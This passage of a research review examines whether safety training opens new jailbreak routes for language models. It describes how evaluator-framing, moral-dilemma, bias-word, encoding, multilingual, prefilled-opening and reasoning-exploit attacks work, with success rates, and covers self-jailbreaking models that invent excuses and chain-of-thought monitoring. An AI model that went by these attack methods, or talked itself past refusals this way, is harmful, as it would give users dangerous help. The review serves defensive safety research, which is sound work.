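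The ablation's strongest support for the theory comes from adding the evaluator framing, the ingredient that should trigger the model's safety judgement. On GPT-4o, the central request alone succeeded 2.3% of the time, and adding the framing raised this to 93.7%. On Qwen3 235B, the same step raised the success rate from 18.8% to 97.5%.

Playing an evaluator is a kind of role-play, and role-play works as an attack even without any appeal to safety judgement. MLCommons found that role-play and template attacks had the highest average rate of unsafe replies of any category it reported, at 35.7%. To separate the effect of role-play from the effect of appealing to safety judgement, researchers would have to give the models an equally elaborate role that involved no judgement of harm.

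On GPT-5, however, removing the evaluator framing raised the attack's success rate from 33.7% to 60.6%. If access to safety judgement made the model vulnerable, removing the framing should have lowered the rate.

### Retraining the judgement

The researchers tried to get past these confounds with a retraining experiment. They used reinforcement learning to alter the safety judgement of four open models without changing the models' size or original training data. Training made one pass through 4,096 examples, each consisting of a user's request and an assistant's reply. The model had to reason about whether the reply was harmful and then answer yes or no.

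The researchers rewarded a model for matching the correct label to improve its judgement, and gave rewards at random to degrade it. They report that better judgement made the attack more successful and worse judgement made it less successful, and they describe the link as causal.

Degrading judgement cut the attack's success rate by 56.7 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 1.3 to 3.4 points on the other three models. The paper's abstract describes degraded judgement as immunising a model against the attack, but that description may fit only Llama 3.1 8B.

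The small changes are not surprising, because a random reward is as likely to follow a right answer as a wrong one, so on average it pushes a model in no particular direction. A short run of such training might leave most models nearly unchanged but disrupt one of them. The large fall on Llama 3.1 8B could then come from general disruption and have little to do with judgement. Checking whether Llama's ability to follow other complicated instructions fell in the same proportion would test this. Repeating the random training with different seeds would also help, because one large fall among four could be due to chance in a single run.

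Rewarding correct answers raises a different difficulty, because it trains a model in a format as well as in safety judgement. The model learns to read a request and a reply, act as an evaluator and give a verdict. The attack puts the model in a similar position, so a retrained model might go along with it more readily because the format is familiar. Training the same models to sort spam from ordinary mail in that format would show how much of the effect comes from familiarity.

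More important for the question of safety training, the experiment changed how well the models classified harm (J) but did not try to lower p by training them to refuse it. Real safety training aims to lower p and probably changes both. The experiment therefore provides some evidence, mostly from one model, that safety judgement can be a vulnerability when everything else is held fixed. It cannot show that ordinary safety training makes models more vulnerable, since a developer who improved a model's judgement would be unlikely to leave its refusals unchanged.

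### Judging harm and acting on the judgement

Better judgement of harm is doubtful evidence of more safety training, because models often recognise harm and comply anyway, as Kabir and Tiganj's altered models did. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 500 disguised harmful requests, once to classify and once to answer. Qwen2.5 72B identified every request as harmful but resisted only 21% of them.

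The same separation appears when developers adapt a model to a customer's harmless data, which can accidentally weaken its refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 such models and found that compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. A simple classifier fitted to the original models' activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

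A model's safety judgement is therefore a poor measure of how much safety training it has had or how well that training worked. The correlation across 30 models could be real and still be weak evidence of what happens when a developer adds more safety training.

Ding and colleagues also tried to close the gap between a model's judgement of harm and its behaviour. In their method, the model answers a request and then judges both the request and its own reply. It earns the highest reward when it recognises a harmful request and replies safely, and the largest penalty when it recognises the harm and helps anyway. To discourage over-refusal, the method also lowers the reward for safe replies that don't suit the request. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 34% to zero on Llama 3.1 8B and from 81% to zero on Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen had recognised the harm and complied anyway in 62%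 of cases before this training, and in none afterwards.

Those figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the models were trained on the same four attacks used to test them. Ordinary training on examples of safe replies also brought the averages down to 4% and 6%. But Ding and colleagues report that their method's improvement carried over to attacks and requests outside the training set, and that teaching the resulting models to classify a few more harmful examples made their answers safer still.

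That last result is nearly the opposite of the retraining experiment in *Safety Paradox*. Better classification went with more successful attacks in that experiment, but with fewer in Ding and colleagues' models, which had learned to act on their own judgement. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different attacks. Ding and colleagues' work came out before Posterior Attack, and it would be worth running that attack on a model trained their way. If the model resisted, the danger would lie in judgement that the model does not act on, rather than in better judgement itself.

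### Giving the model time to reason

Reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to apply its judgement to what it is about to write, and the researchers tested whether this helps. On GPT-OSS-20B, the effect was dramatic:

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning, in tokens | Success of Posterior Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.7% |
| Low | 55 | 91.2% |
| Medium | 484 | 6.9% |
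| High | 3,843 | 0.2% |

At high effort, the attack never succeeded on the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers credit deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. In their case studies, the models stated the relevant rules in their reasoning even though the conversation had not mentioned them. GPT-OSS normally reasons before it answers, and the researchers had to suppress this, so the 98.7% was measured outside the conditions the model was trained for. The fall from 91.2% to 0.2% does not depend on suppressing the reasoning.

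The pattern was less clear for GPT-5. Jailbreaks succeeded 99.0% of the time on GPT-5 Chat and 33.7% of the time on GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, but these are different models. On GPT-5, the success rate rose to around 51.5% at medium and high effort.

Reasoning gave other developers' models little protection or none. It reduced the jailbreak success rate on Google's Gemma 4 26B from 98.8% to 76.3%, but raised it on Qwen 3.6 35B from 43.5% to 95.2%. The rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 93.7% and 96.2% at every setting, but the model wrote only about 120 tokens of reasoning each time, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of longer reasoning.

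The GPT-OSS results don't easily fit a simple version of the paradox. Reasoning about safety should improve a model's judgement of harm, and under the formula better judgement should help the attacker, but the attack stopped working. The Qwen results fit the paradox better, but they fit the explanation from general ability equally well, because reasoning also helps a model carry out complicated instructions. The purpose a model has learned to use its reasoning for seems to matter more than how much it reasons.

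Results from a different task support the GPT-OSS pattern. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful aim a model must piece together from separate parts. On GPT-OSS-120B, the share of safe replies to the shortest prompts rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium effort, and then only to 92% at high effort. But the protection depends on the attack. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), two attacks that exploit the reasoning process succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-OSS at every level of effort.

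## Attack experiments: moral dilemmas and visible safety reasoning

If a model reasons about whether to help, an attacker can influence its decision by supplying the premises. Suppose a model refuses every request for instructions on making poison. An attacker can trick it by disguising the request, but can't persuade it that the request deserves an answer, because its decision doesn't depend on reasons. If the model instead weighs the good an answer might do against the harm, it has to consider the attacker's reasons, and it usually has no way to check them.

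Suppose the second model helps whenever

q × B > H

where B is the number of lives that the user says an answer would save, q is the probability that the story is true, and H is the expected number of lives lost if it is false. With q at 1% and H at 10, a story about saving 100 lives gives 1 on the left, and the model refuses. A story about saving 10,000 lives gives 100, and the model helps. The bigger story costs the attacker nothing.

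A model with better judgement would lower q as the story became more extreme. It might also consider what would happen if it gave the same answer to everyone who told that story, and conclude that it should always refuse. So although weighing values exposes a model to argument, how much this matters depends on how the model treats claims it can't check.

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) argues that models are vulnerable because they reason too little about values. He argues that most jailbreaks set the norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness against each other. People face similar manipulation, and often resist it by stopping to think about which norm matters more in the situation. Millière thinks training has given models habits of response without the ability to resolve such conflicts.

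### Harmful requests as dilemmas

Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, tested an attack called TRIAL, which presents a harmful request as the lesser evil in an ethical dilemma. It relies on a model's willingness to take a side and its tendency to stay consistent with what it has already said. A second language model conducts the conversation, which lasts up to six turns. The researchers ran TRIAL and eight other attacks on 100 harmful requests:

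| Model | TRIAL | Best of the other eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 87% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 49% |
| Vicuna 13B | 52% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 37% |

Another attack did better than TRIAL on four of the eight models. Even TRIAL's 87% success rate on GLM-4-Plus is weak evidence of a specifically ethical weakness, because an attack that only disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it succeeded 83% of the time. The rates also depend on the requests and the judge. TRIAL's success rate on GPT-4o was 86% on a different set of requests with a different judge.

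The dilemmas in the table are utilitarian, meaning they appeal to the best overall outcome. Chua and colleagues also wrote versions based on duty, on good character and on care for people close to the decision-maker. Success rates across the four versions ranged from 58% to 70% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 76% to 79% on DeepSeek-V3 and from 46% to 61% on GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in moral reasoning generally. But all four versions share a vivid story, a forced choice and several turns of pressure, and those features could explain the attacks' success. Testing a story of the same length about a choice with no moral content would help separate the two explanations.

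Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks*, came closer to such a control. They added short statements of conflict to harmful requests, without any story or further turns. On QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, attacks with dilemmas succeeded 37% to 44% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The same prompt format without the conflict succeeded only 2% to 19% of the time, so the conflict clearly made the attacks more effective.

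Non-moral conflicts also worked. On one set of requests, setting brevity against completeness succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save many and 35% for one in which refusing would put the user in danger. This suggests that models handle competing instructions badly in general, a problem close to the competing objectives described in *Jailbroken*.

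Attacks that appeal to particular moral values have also had high success rates. In *Moral Combat*, Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy (2026) used a group of AI agents to recast refused requests as serving some moral value and to supply historical precedents. Without the attack, four of the five models they tested refused every request, and Grok-3 fulfilled 10%. With up to five attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 92% of 50 requests for GPT-4.1 and on all 50 for three other models.

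These rates overstate what the tested models wrote, because another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the final answer in every run. The researchers also rated the tested models' own replies to the recast requests, on a scale where 7 out of 10 counts as a full answer. The average scores ranged from 2.6 for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 7.1 for DeepSeek-V3.1, the only model to reach 7.

On a questionnaire about moral values, all five models gave the most weight to care and fairness. About 70% of the agents' attacks appealed to liberty or authority. Khorramrouz and colleagues suggest that guardrails may be weaker against arguments from values that models emphasise less. If so, the weakness would be a gap left by safety training, and training on a wider range of values might narrow it. But the agents picked the appeals that seemed most plausible, and the frequency of these appeals does not show how well they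 worked.

### Did ethical training open this route?

Chua and colleagues did not compare a model before and after ethical training, so TRIAL's success does not show that the training created the weakness. A model trained only to follow instructions might be vulnerable to the same dilemmas, or might answer the harmful request without one. Claude 3.7 was the most resistant model in their comparison, although Anthropic trains its models on an explicit set of values. This is only weak evidence against the idea that ethical training makes a model easier to persuade, because the models differ in many other ways.

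Liu and colleagues also tested three small reasoning models with extra safety training. Attacks using dilemmas succeeded on at most 1.3% of requests, and those using other conflicts on at most 3%. Two of the models had learned from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of reasoning about written safety policies. Their low rates are evidence against the idea that teaching a model to reason about safety makes it easier to argue with. But the study did not attack the same models without the extra training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

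### Where the refusal goes

Chua and colleagues also looked inside two models to see why dilemmas work. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it to dilemmas. In Mistral 7B, the classifiers flagged nearly all the harmful dilemmas up to layer 8 of 32. The share flagged dropped sharply between layers 10 and 12 and was close to zero by layer 15. The share of plainly worded harmful requests flagged stayed at around 90%.

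A second method converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word. On harmful dilemmas, refusal words became more probable at layers 10 to 14 and had almost vanished by layer 20. The researchers conclude that the model first detects the harm and that ethical reasoning then suppresses the signal.

The dilemmas seem to move the model's activations away from the region associated with harmful requests, but the experiment does not show that ethical reasoning is the cause. By layer 15, the classifiers' detection rate had fallen to almost nothing for harmless dilemmas too, which suggests that the early classifiers had been flagging those as well, and they may have been reacting to grim vocabulary. In a later test on Llama 3.1 8B, harm detectors trained on early layers nearly always failed to recognise other attacks, and the researchers themselves suggest that those detectors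 capture surface patterns.

During successful attacks, both models complied even though their last-layer activations pointed strongly towards refusal. Chua and colleagues say that a model's words are already determined in the middle layers, before the safety signal returns. But these models compute each word from the last layer's output, so the middle layers can't fix the words in advance. More likely, the direction the researchers measured does not control refusal in the last layer.

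### Explaining a dilemma without helping

Chua and colleagues' defence, Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR), trains a model to distinguish between explaining an ethical question and giving usable help with a harmful act. The model can discuss whether the act would be justified, but should not provide instructions for it.

ERR adds a small classifier at layer 12 that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a prompt has a malicious purpose. This estimate controls the strength of extra weights added to layers 16 to 31. For a harmless prompt, the estimate should be close to 0, which leaves the model almost unchanged.

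The researchers compared ERR with three other defences. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its internal states become incoherent when it starts to produce harmful content. RepBend pushes the internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart. RATIONAL trains a model to write out its safety reasoning before it answers. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Version | Success of TRIAL | Over-refusal on three tests | General knowledge score | Coding score |
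|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 7%, 3%, 42% | 61% | 84.8% |
| Circuit Breakers | 13% | 2%, 58%, 93% | 53% | 84.0% |
| RepBend | 20% | 9%, 2%, 22% | 62% | 82.2% |
| RATIONAL | 3% | 25%, 77%, 88% | 41% | 71.6% |
| ERR | 1% | 14%, 27%, 60% | 56% | 86.2% |
| ERR with full attack conversations | 0% | 4%, 3%, 19% | 51% | 82.4% |

Training on full attack conversations gave the best combination of resistance to attacks and low over-refusal, though the general knowledge score fell by ten points. RepBend kept the model's abilities nearly intact, but the TRIAL attack still succeeded a fifth of the time. On Mistral 7B, standard ERR cut TRIAL's success rate from 44% to 1% but also lowered the coding score from 66% to 52.4%.

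ERR also had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on scenarios that TRIAL generated. One appendix lists the test set, StrongREJECT, among the sources of ERR's training data, but another omits it. If the first list is right, the model may already have seen some of the test requests. Two attacks that do not use TRIAL's dilemmas provide better evidence. On Llama, standard ERR reduced the success rate of an attack based on persuasion from 20% to zero and that of an attack based on disguise from 23% to zero.

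A filter outside the model can also help. In a test with 50 requests, the classifier Llama Guard 3 reduced TRIAL's success rate from 76% to 16% on DeepSeek-V3, but only from 56% to 36% on GPT-4o. The filter takes no part in the conversation, so it has no earlier position to stay consistent with.

### Deliberative alignment and displayed reasoning

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant rules into the model's prompt and collects examples of the model reasoning about them and answering. It then deletes the rules from those prompts and trains the model on the examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a reward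 model with access to the rules scores the answers.

OpenAI argues that earlier methods made models infer the rules from many labelled examples and gave them no time to think about borderline cases. It reports that o1, an early model trained with the newer method, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Improving both is harder than improving one, since a model can avoid every jailbreak by refusing everything. But o1 was also more capable than GPT-4o, so the comparison does not isolate the safety method's effect.

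Later evidence is mixed. Longer reasoning almost completely stopped Posterior Attack on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models but not on most other developers' models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some of the unsafe behaviour that survives this kind of training to the base model, which would mean the training failed to remove that behaviour rather than caused it.

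Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *H-CoT* that attackers could exploit the safety reasoning that some models displayed to users. These attacks reduced refusal rates from 98% to below 2%.

This attack is one of the better candidates for a new route created by safety training, because a model that did not reason about safety would have no such reasoning to exploit. But the attack may only have removed the protection that safety training had added. It also depended on the developer's decision to show users the model's safety reasoning, which a developer can train a model to do privately.

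Many developers now keep raw reasoning private. The software developer Armin Ronacher writes in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that closed models usually hide it and open-weight models reveal it. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the company's open-weight models return raw reasoning, but its hosted models do not. Developers may hide raw reasoning for reasons other than H-CoT. It is often long and confusing, which Ronacher considers a good reason to keep it apart from what users normally see.

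Hiding reasoning is also an imperfect defence, because a 2026 paper that Ronacher mentions showed how to extract it from closed models. Developers also still need to read the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Developers can still do this when the reasoning is hidden from users, but it would be harder if the model reasoned less in readable text. Safety researchers raised that concern about OpenAI's Astra in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

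### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

A model can also produce the bad argument itself. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied safety-trained models before and after further training in reasoning about mathematics, science or code. This further training had no ethical aim. Before it, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores of 2 or more as harmful, so the totals may include some fairly mild answers.

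The model's reasoning often contained an excuse the user had never offered. For example, one model that was asked how to steal customers' card details supposed the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Others decided a request was hypothetical or educational. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It accounted for roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so most models must have had other weaknesses too.

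The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, their reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach paused one model whenever it wrote an excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving everything before that sentence unchanged. Across 102 cases, the excuses shifted the model's activations towards compliance and away from perceiving harm, while the rewritten sentences had almost no effect. Strengthening the internal signal for harm after an excuse also brought back refusals. These results are good evidence that the excuses helped cause the harmful answers.

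Self-jailbreaking resembles the dilemma attacks because the model accepts an unverified story and acts on it. But this weakness appeared after models that already had safety training were trained on mathematics and code. For one of the affected model families, the training data did not contain the phrases typical of the excuses. A model can therefore become worse at resisting bad arguments without learning anything new about ethics. Yong and Bach note that earlier researchers made reasoning models much safer just by stopping them from reasoning.

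Adding a little safety reasoning data largely fixed the problem. Yong and Bach retrained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same 1,000 science and mathematics problems, plus 50 examples from STAR-1. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability, though about 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse. The extra data had made the model less inclined to comply, so it could write an excuse and still refuse. As in Ding and colleagues' experiments, the training seems to have worked by changing what the model did with its reasoning.

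### Firm rules or judgement?

The main argument for firm rules is that an attacker can't negotiate with them. Rules also resist repeated attempts better, as long as the model applies them consistently, because judgement that varies between attempts gives a persistent attacker more chances. GPT-4.1 was inconsistent in this way in Khorramrouz and colleagues' tests. Over five attempts, it always blocked the attack on 8% of requests, never blocked it on 34%, and blocked it only some of the time on the other 58%.

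A rule protects a model only when the model recognises that the rule applies, so attackers can get around it by disguising their requests. A rule broad enough to catch every disguise will also block legitimate questions. Philosophy students and doctors have good reasons to discuss terrible choices with a chatbot, and a model that always refused would be of little use to them. A model that uses judgement can consider the purpose of a question and handle cases that no rule covers, which is why Millière thinks better deliberation would make models harder to manipulate.

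In a rough comparison drawn from Chua and colleagues' table, RATIONAL, which has the model reason about safety, resisted dilemmas better than Circuit Breakers, which blocks harmful content without reasoning. On Llama, TRIAL succeeded 3% of the time against RATIONAL and 13% against Circuit Breakers. On Mistral, the rates were 5% and 11%. Reasoning about ethics therefore does not necessarily make a model easier to persuade. But RATIONAL refused so many harmless requests that its resistance may come more from general caution than from good judgement.

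Developers' published principles combine the two approaches. The blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes OpenAI's Model Spec as "a list of the model's values" that consists largely of edge cases. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec separate rules that users cannot override from defaults they can change. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules but sets a few hard constraints, including one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic wants Claude to keep to these constraints even when Claude finds an argument for breaking them plausible.

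ERR applies a similar idea to ordinary harmful requests, since a model trained that way can discuss an argument at length without acting on it. The experiments do not show how far firm rules should extend. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same requests, teaching one to refuse flatly and the other to weigh reasons. It would then compare how often each copy gave in to moral-dilemma attacks and how often it refused legitimate questions.

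## Paired-prompt experiments: where safety training protects unevenly

In a paired-prompt experiment, researchers send a model two versions of the same harmful request that differ in one feature, such as the language or a word describing the user. If the success rates differ by more than chance would explain, that feature caused the difference. The moral-dilemma attacks changed the story, the pressure and the number of turns at once, so it is harder to tell which change affected the results.

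Two success rates alone do not show how easily chance could have produced the difference between them. In an invented example, 46 of 100 requests succeed without a certain word and 54 succeed with it. If eight refusals became successes when the word was added and no successes became refusals, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in a hundred. If 20 refusals became successes and 12 successes became refusals, the totals would be the same, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

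Even a real gap does not show that safety training made anything worse. Suppose both versions of a prompt succeed 90% of the time before training, and afterwards one succeeds 10% of the time and the other 30%. Training created the whole 20-point gap, yet even the more successful version works far less often than before.

### BiasJailbreak

In *Do LLMs Have Political Correctness?*, Lee and Seong (2024) tested whether a model's response to a harmful request depends on the user's social group. Their attack, BiasJailbreak, relies on the model treating some groups more leniently than others. They framed 100 harmful requests as fiction-writing tasks and varied only the word describing the writer. The models generated these words by listing terms for privileged and marginalised groups.

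Words for marginalised groups had the higher average success rate in all nine models:

| Model | No group word | Marginalised | Privileged | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 54.7% | 41.9% | 12.8 |
| Llama 2 | 24.0% | 28.1% | 19.3% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.0% | 33.7% | 27.6% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4 | 21.0% | 24.9% | 19.0% | 5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.0% | 24.2% | 18.5% | 5.7 |
| Phi-mini | 41.0% | 43.9% | 38.3% | 5.6 |
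| Qwen 1.5 | 19.0% | 21.8% | 16.8% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2 | 17.0% | 19.7% | 16.7% | 3.0 |

Part of each gap exists because privileged words made the attack less successful. Compared with no group word, marginalised words raised the success rate by 8.7 points on GPT-4o and by 1.5 to 4.1 points on the other models. The gap also depends on the requests. On a second set of requests, Llama 2's gap was 2.8 points instead of 8.8.

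The results for single words are noisy. In a breakdown that appears to be for Llama 2, only two of the nine marginalised words, "poor" and "Native American", raised the success rate with a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. "Rich" raised it slightly, while "white", "heterosexual" and "straight" lowered it by 7 to 14 points. "Slow", which Lee and Seong included as a neutral control, raised it by 7 points, as much as "poor" did, but with a very wide interval.

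Lee and Seong mainly counted a reply as a success if it lacked a stock refusal phrase, so some of the gap may only reflect how often the model apologised. Using a language model as the judge might not fix this. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that some small models tend to label compliance as evasion when asked to sort replies into four classes.

The proposed defence, BiasDefense, adds text around the request to counteract the bias. On Llama 2, it cut the attack's success rate from 28.1% to 17.1% with words for marginalised groups and from 19.3% to 14.3% with words for privileged groups. It also narrowed the gap on Phi-mini and Qwen 2, but partly by making the attack more successful with words for privileged groups. Lee and Seong say the lower overall average suggests a safer system, but the average of the two rates did not fall on Phi-mini or Qwen 2.

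### Did training against bias cause the gap?

Lee and Seong attribute the gap to biases that developers deliberately introduce to make models behave ethically. The Decoder, a technology news site, speculated that GPT-4o did badly because OpenAI had put more effort into training its models against discrimination. Such training could have this effect, for example, if human raters mark down refusals that look discriminatory and the model learns to give users from marginalised groups the benefit of the doubt.

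But Lee and Seong did not test a base model or a model without anti-bias training, and they acknowledge at one point that the gap could come from training data. Pretraining may have taught the models to associate some groups with particular kinds of story. If fiction about poor characters involves crime more often, a request for a crime story about a poor character will look more ordinary. Writers also seldom describe themselves as white or straight, so a model might treat those words as a sign of hostile content and refuse more often. In that case, safety training would have added protection for one set of prompts without weakening it for the other.

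The word lists also make the argument harder to accept. GPT-4o's list included pairs such as "artisanal" and "mass-produced", which training against discrimination is unlikely to have covered. Each model also had its own list, so GPT-4o's larger gap may partly come from its word choices. Lee and Seong credit Llama 3's low jailbreak success rates to Meta's work on robustness. If they are right, a model with stronger safety training had one of the smallest gaps.

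There seems to be no replication on current models. The closest later work, *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026), varied the group that a request attacks instead of the group the user belongs to. It tested 14 models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, on 43,961 English and Portuguese prompts designed to elicit hate speech against 16 groups. Within a single model, the share of attacks resisted varied by up to 42% depending on the target group. In the paper's illustration, a model refuses a request to attack Black people but complies with one to attack people with disabilities.

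Each group's prompts came from a separate collection of hateful texts, so the comparison is not strictly paired, and some collections may have been harsher than others. Brito and colleagues also found wider gaps in larger models, which they attribute to training that protects prominent groups first. When they gave a model with about a billion parameters extra safety training, its resistance improved even for groups and attack strategies that the training had not covered. This is consistent with the unevenness being a leftover gap that more training can narrow.

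### Incomplete coverage and competing objectives

In 2023, *Jailbroken* tested its two explanations, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since superseded. The tests used 32 harmful requests, and the replies were labelled by hand.

Mismatched generalisation is a gap left when safety training does not cover all of a model's abilities. Requests in a standard text encoding succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3, compared with 3% and 0% for plain requests. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, encoded requests succeeded only 3% of the time because the model usually could not read them.

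In a more recent example, *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested the same harmful requests in ten languages. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to between 3% and 8% of plain requests in every language. Under one attack, the rate was 5% in Turkish, 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. Under another, the rates in Bengali (63%) and English (61%) were similar, so the weakness depended on both the language and the attack. A shortage of training text cannot fully explain the differences, since the first attack worked twice as often in German as in English. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026) likewise attributes the weakness it studies to how safety training generalises rather than to the dialects.

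An attacker can exploit competing objectives by adding a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the reply that is hard to obey while refusing. One such attack succeeded 22% of the time on GPT-4, but only 6% when the researchers changed the instruction so that it no longer discouraged refusal. A second attack's success rate fell from 25% to zero when they reversed its instructions. These comparisons are good evidence that the conflict between following instructions and refusing helps these attacks succeed.

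This could be a new route, since it depends on helpfulness training. But some of the pressure to comply comes from pretraining, because text that begins by agreeing to a request seldom turns into a refusal. *Jailbroken* describes its confirmation as indirect and does not compare the models with versions trained only to follow instructions.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) recreated both kinds of failure in small models trained on an artificial language. The models learned to carry out operations on strings of symbols, and safety training then taught them to return a null token for combinations marked as unsafe. This training made small changes to the weights that mainly affected unsafe inputs. Jailbreak inputs of both kinds produced activations resembling those of safe inputs, so the changes had little effect on them. Similar experiments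 on Llama models supported this explanation. On this evidence, even attacks based on competing objectives seem to work mainly by avoiding the protection that training added.

BiasJailbreak may work in a similar way. Lee and Seong mapped the activations of three models and found that the attack's prompts lay close to harmless prompts in Phi-mini, the most vulnerable of the three, and closer to harmful ones in Llama 3, the least vulnerable.

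Jailbreaks may raise the success rate sharply in some categories of harm because those categories had more protection to lose. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the rate of unsafe replies to plain requests ranged from 1.6% for violent crimes to 20.3% for sexual content. Under attack, the rates ranged only from 14.8% to 22.7%. The attacks removed most of the difference between well-protected and poorly protected categories, which fits this explanation.

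### Shallow safety training

Protection can also be uneven within a single reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changes a reply's first few tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers made the base model begin its replies with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve much of its effect by teaching the model to start one.

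The researchers also compared the probabilities that trained and base models assigned to each token of a harmful reply. These probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful reply, the trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. This attack relies on the model continuing text it would rarely have started, and it requires some control over the model's output as well as its prompt.

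A simple formula shows why this is a leftover gap:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harm continues, given that opening)

Suppose the two probabilities on the right are 70% and 95% in the base model, and training cuts the first to 1% without changing the second. The success rate for plain requests then falls from 66.5% to about 1%, but an attacker who can supply the opening still succeeds 95% of the time.

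Shallow training may also explain why safety training is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. They attribute the shallowness partly to the training data, because people who write example refusals don't start by helping and then stop. They also attribute it to the training method, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to penalise. As a remedy, they trained models on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals.

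*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* accepts this diagnosis and attributes the problem to a training signal that weakens later in the reply. Extra training aimed at the tokens that the base model still favoured cut the success rate of forced harmful openings from 90% to 15% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 86% to 44% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on general ability tests barely changed.

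Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that depth is only part of the problem, and that language models also tend to continue whatever kind of reply they have begun. This tendency would explain why safety training is shallow, because once a refusal has started, the base model already predicts the rest well and the later tokens teach it little. Their theorem describes an idealised version of the effect, since it assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each next token, whereas the measured probabilities were around 50%.

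If they are right, harmful text should be able to redirect a reply at any point. Lyu and colleagues tested this by interrupting refusals partway through, which produced harmful replies more than 75% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B. They then gave Llama 2 7B Chat three kinds of further training and measured the success of both attacks, here with 50 tokens of harmful text:

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through |
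|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovering from harmful openings | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovering from harmful text at varied points | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Lyu and colleagues say that training on harmful openings "transfers poorly" to the second attack, but the training still cut that attack's success rate by almost three quarters. Deeper safety training therefore seems to solve most, but not all, of the problem on this test. A developer would also have to check whether such training increases over-refusal.

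### Political restrictions and insecure code

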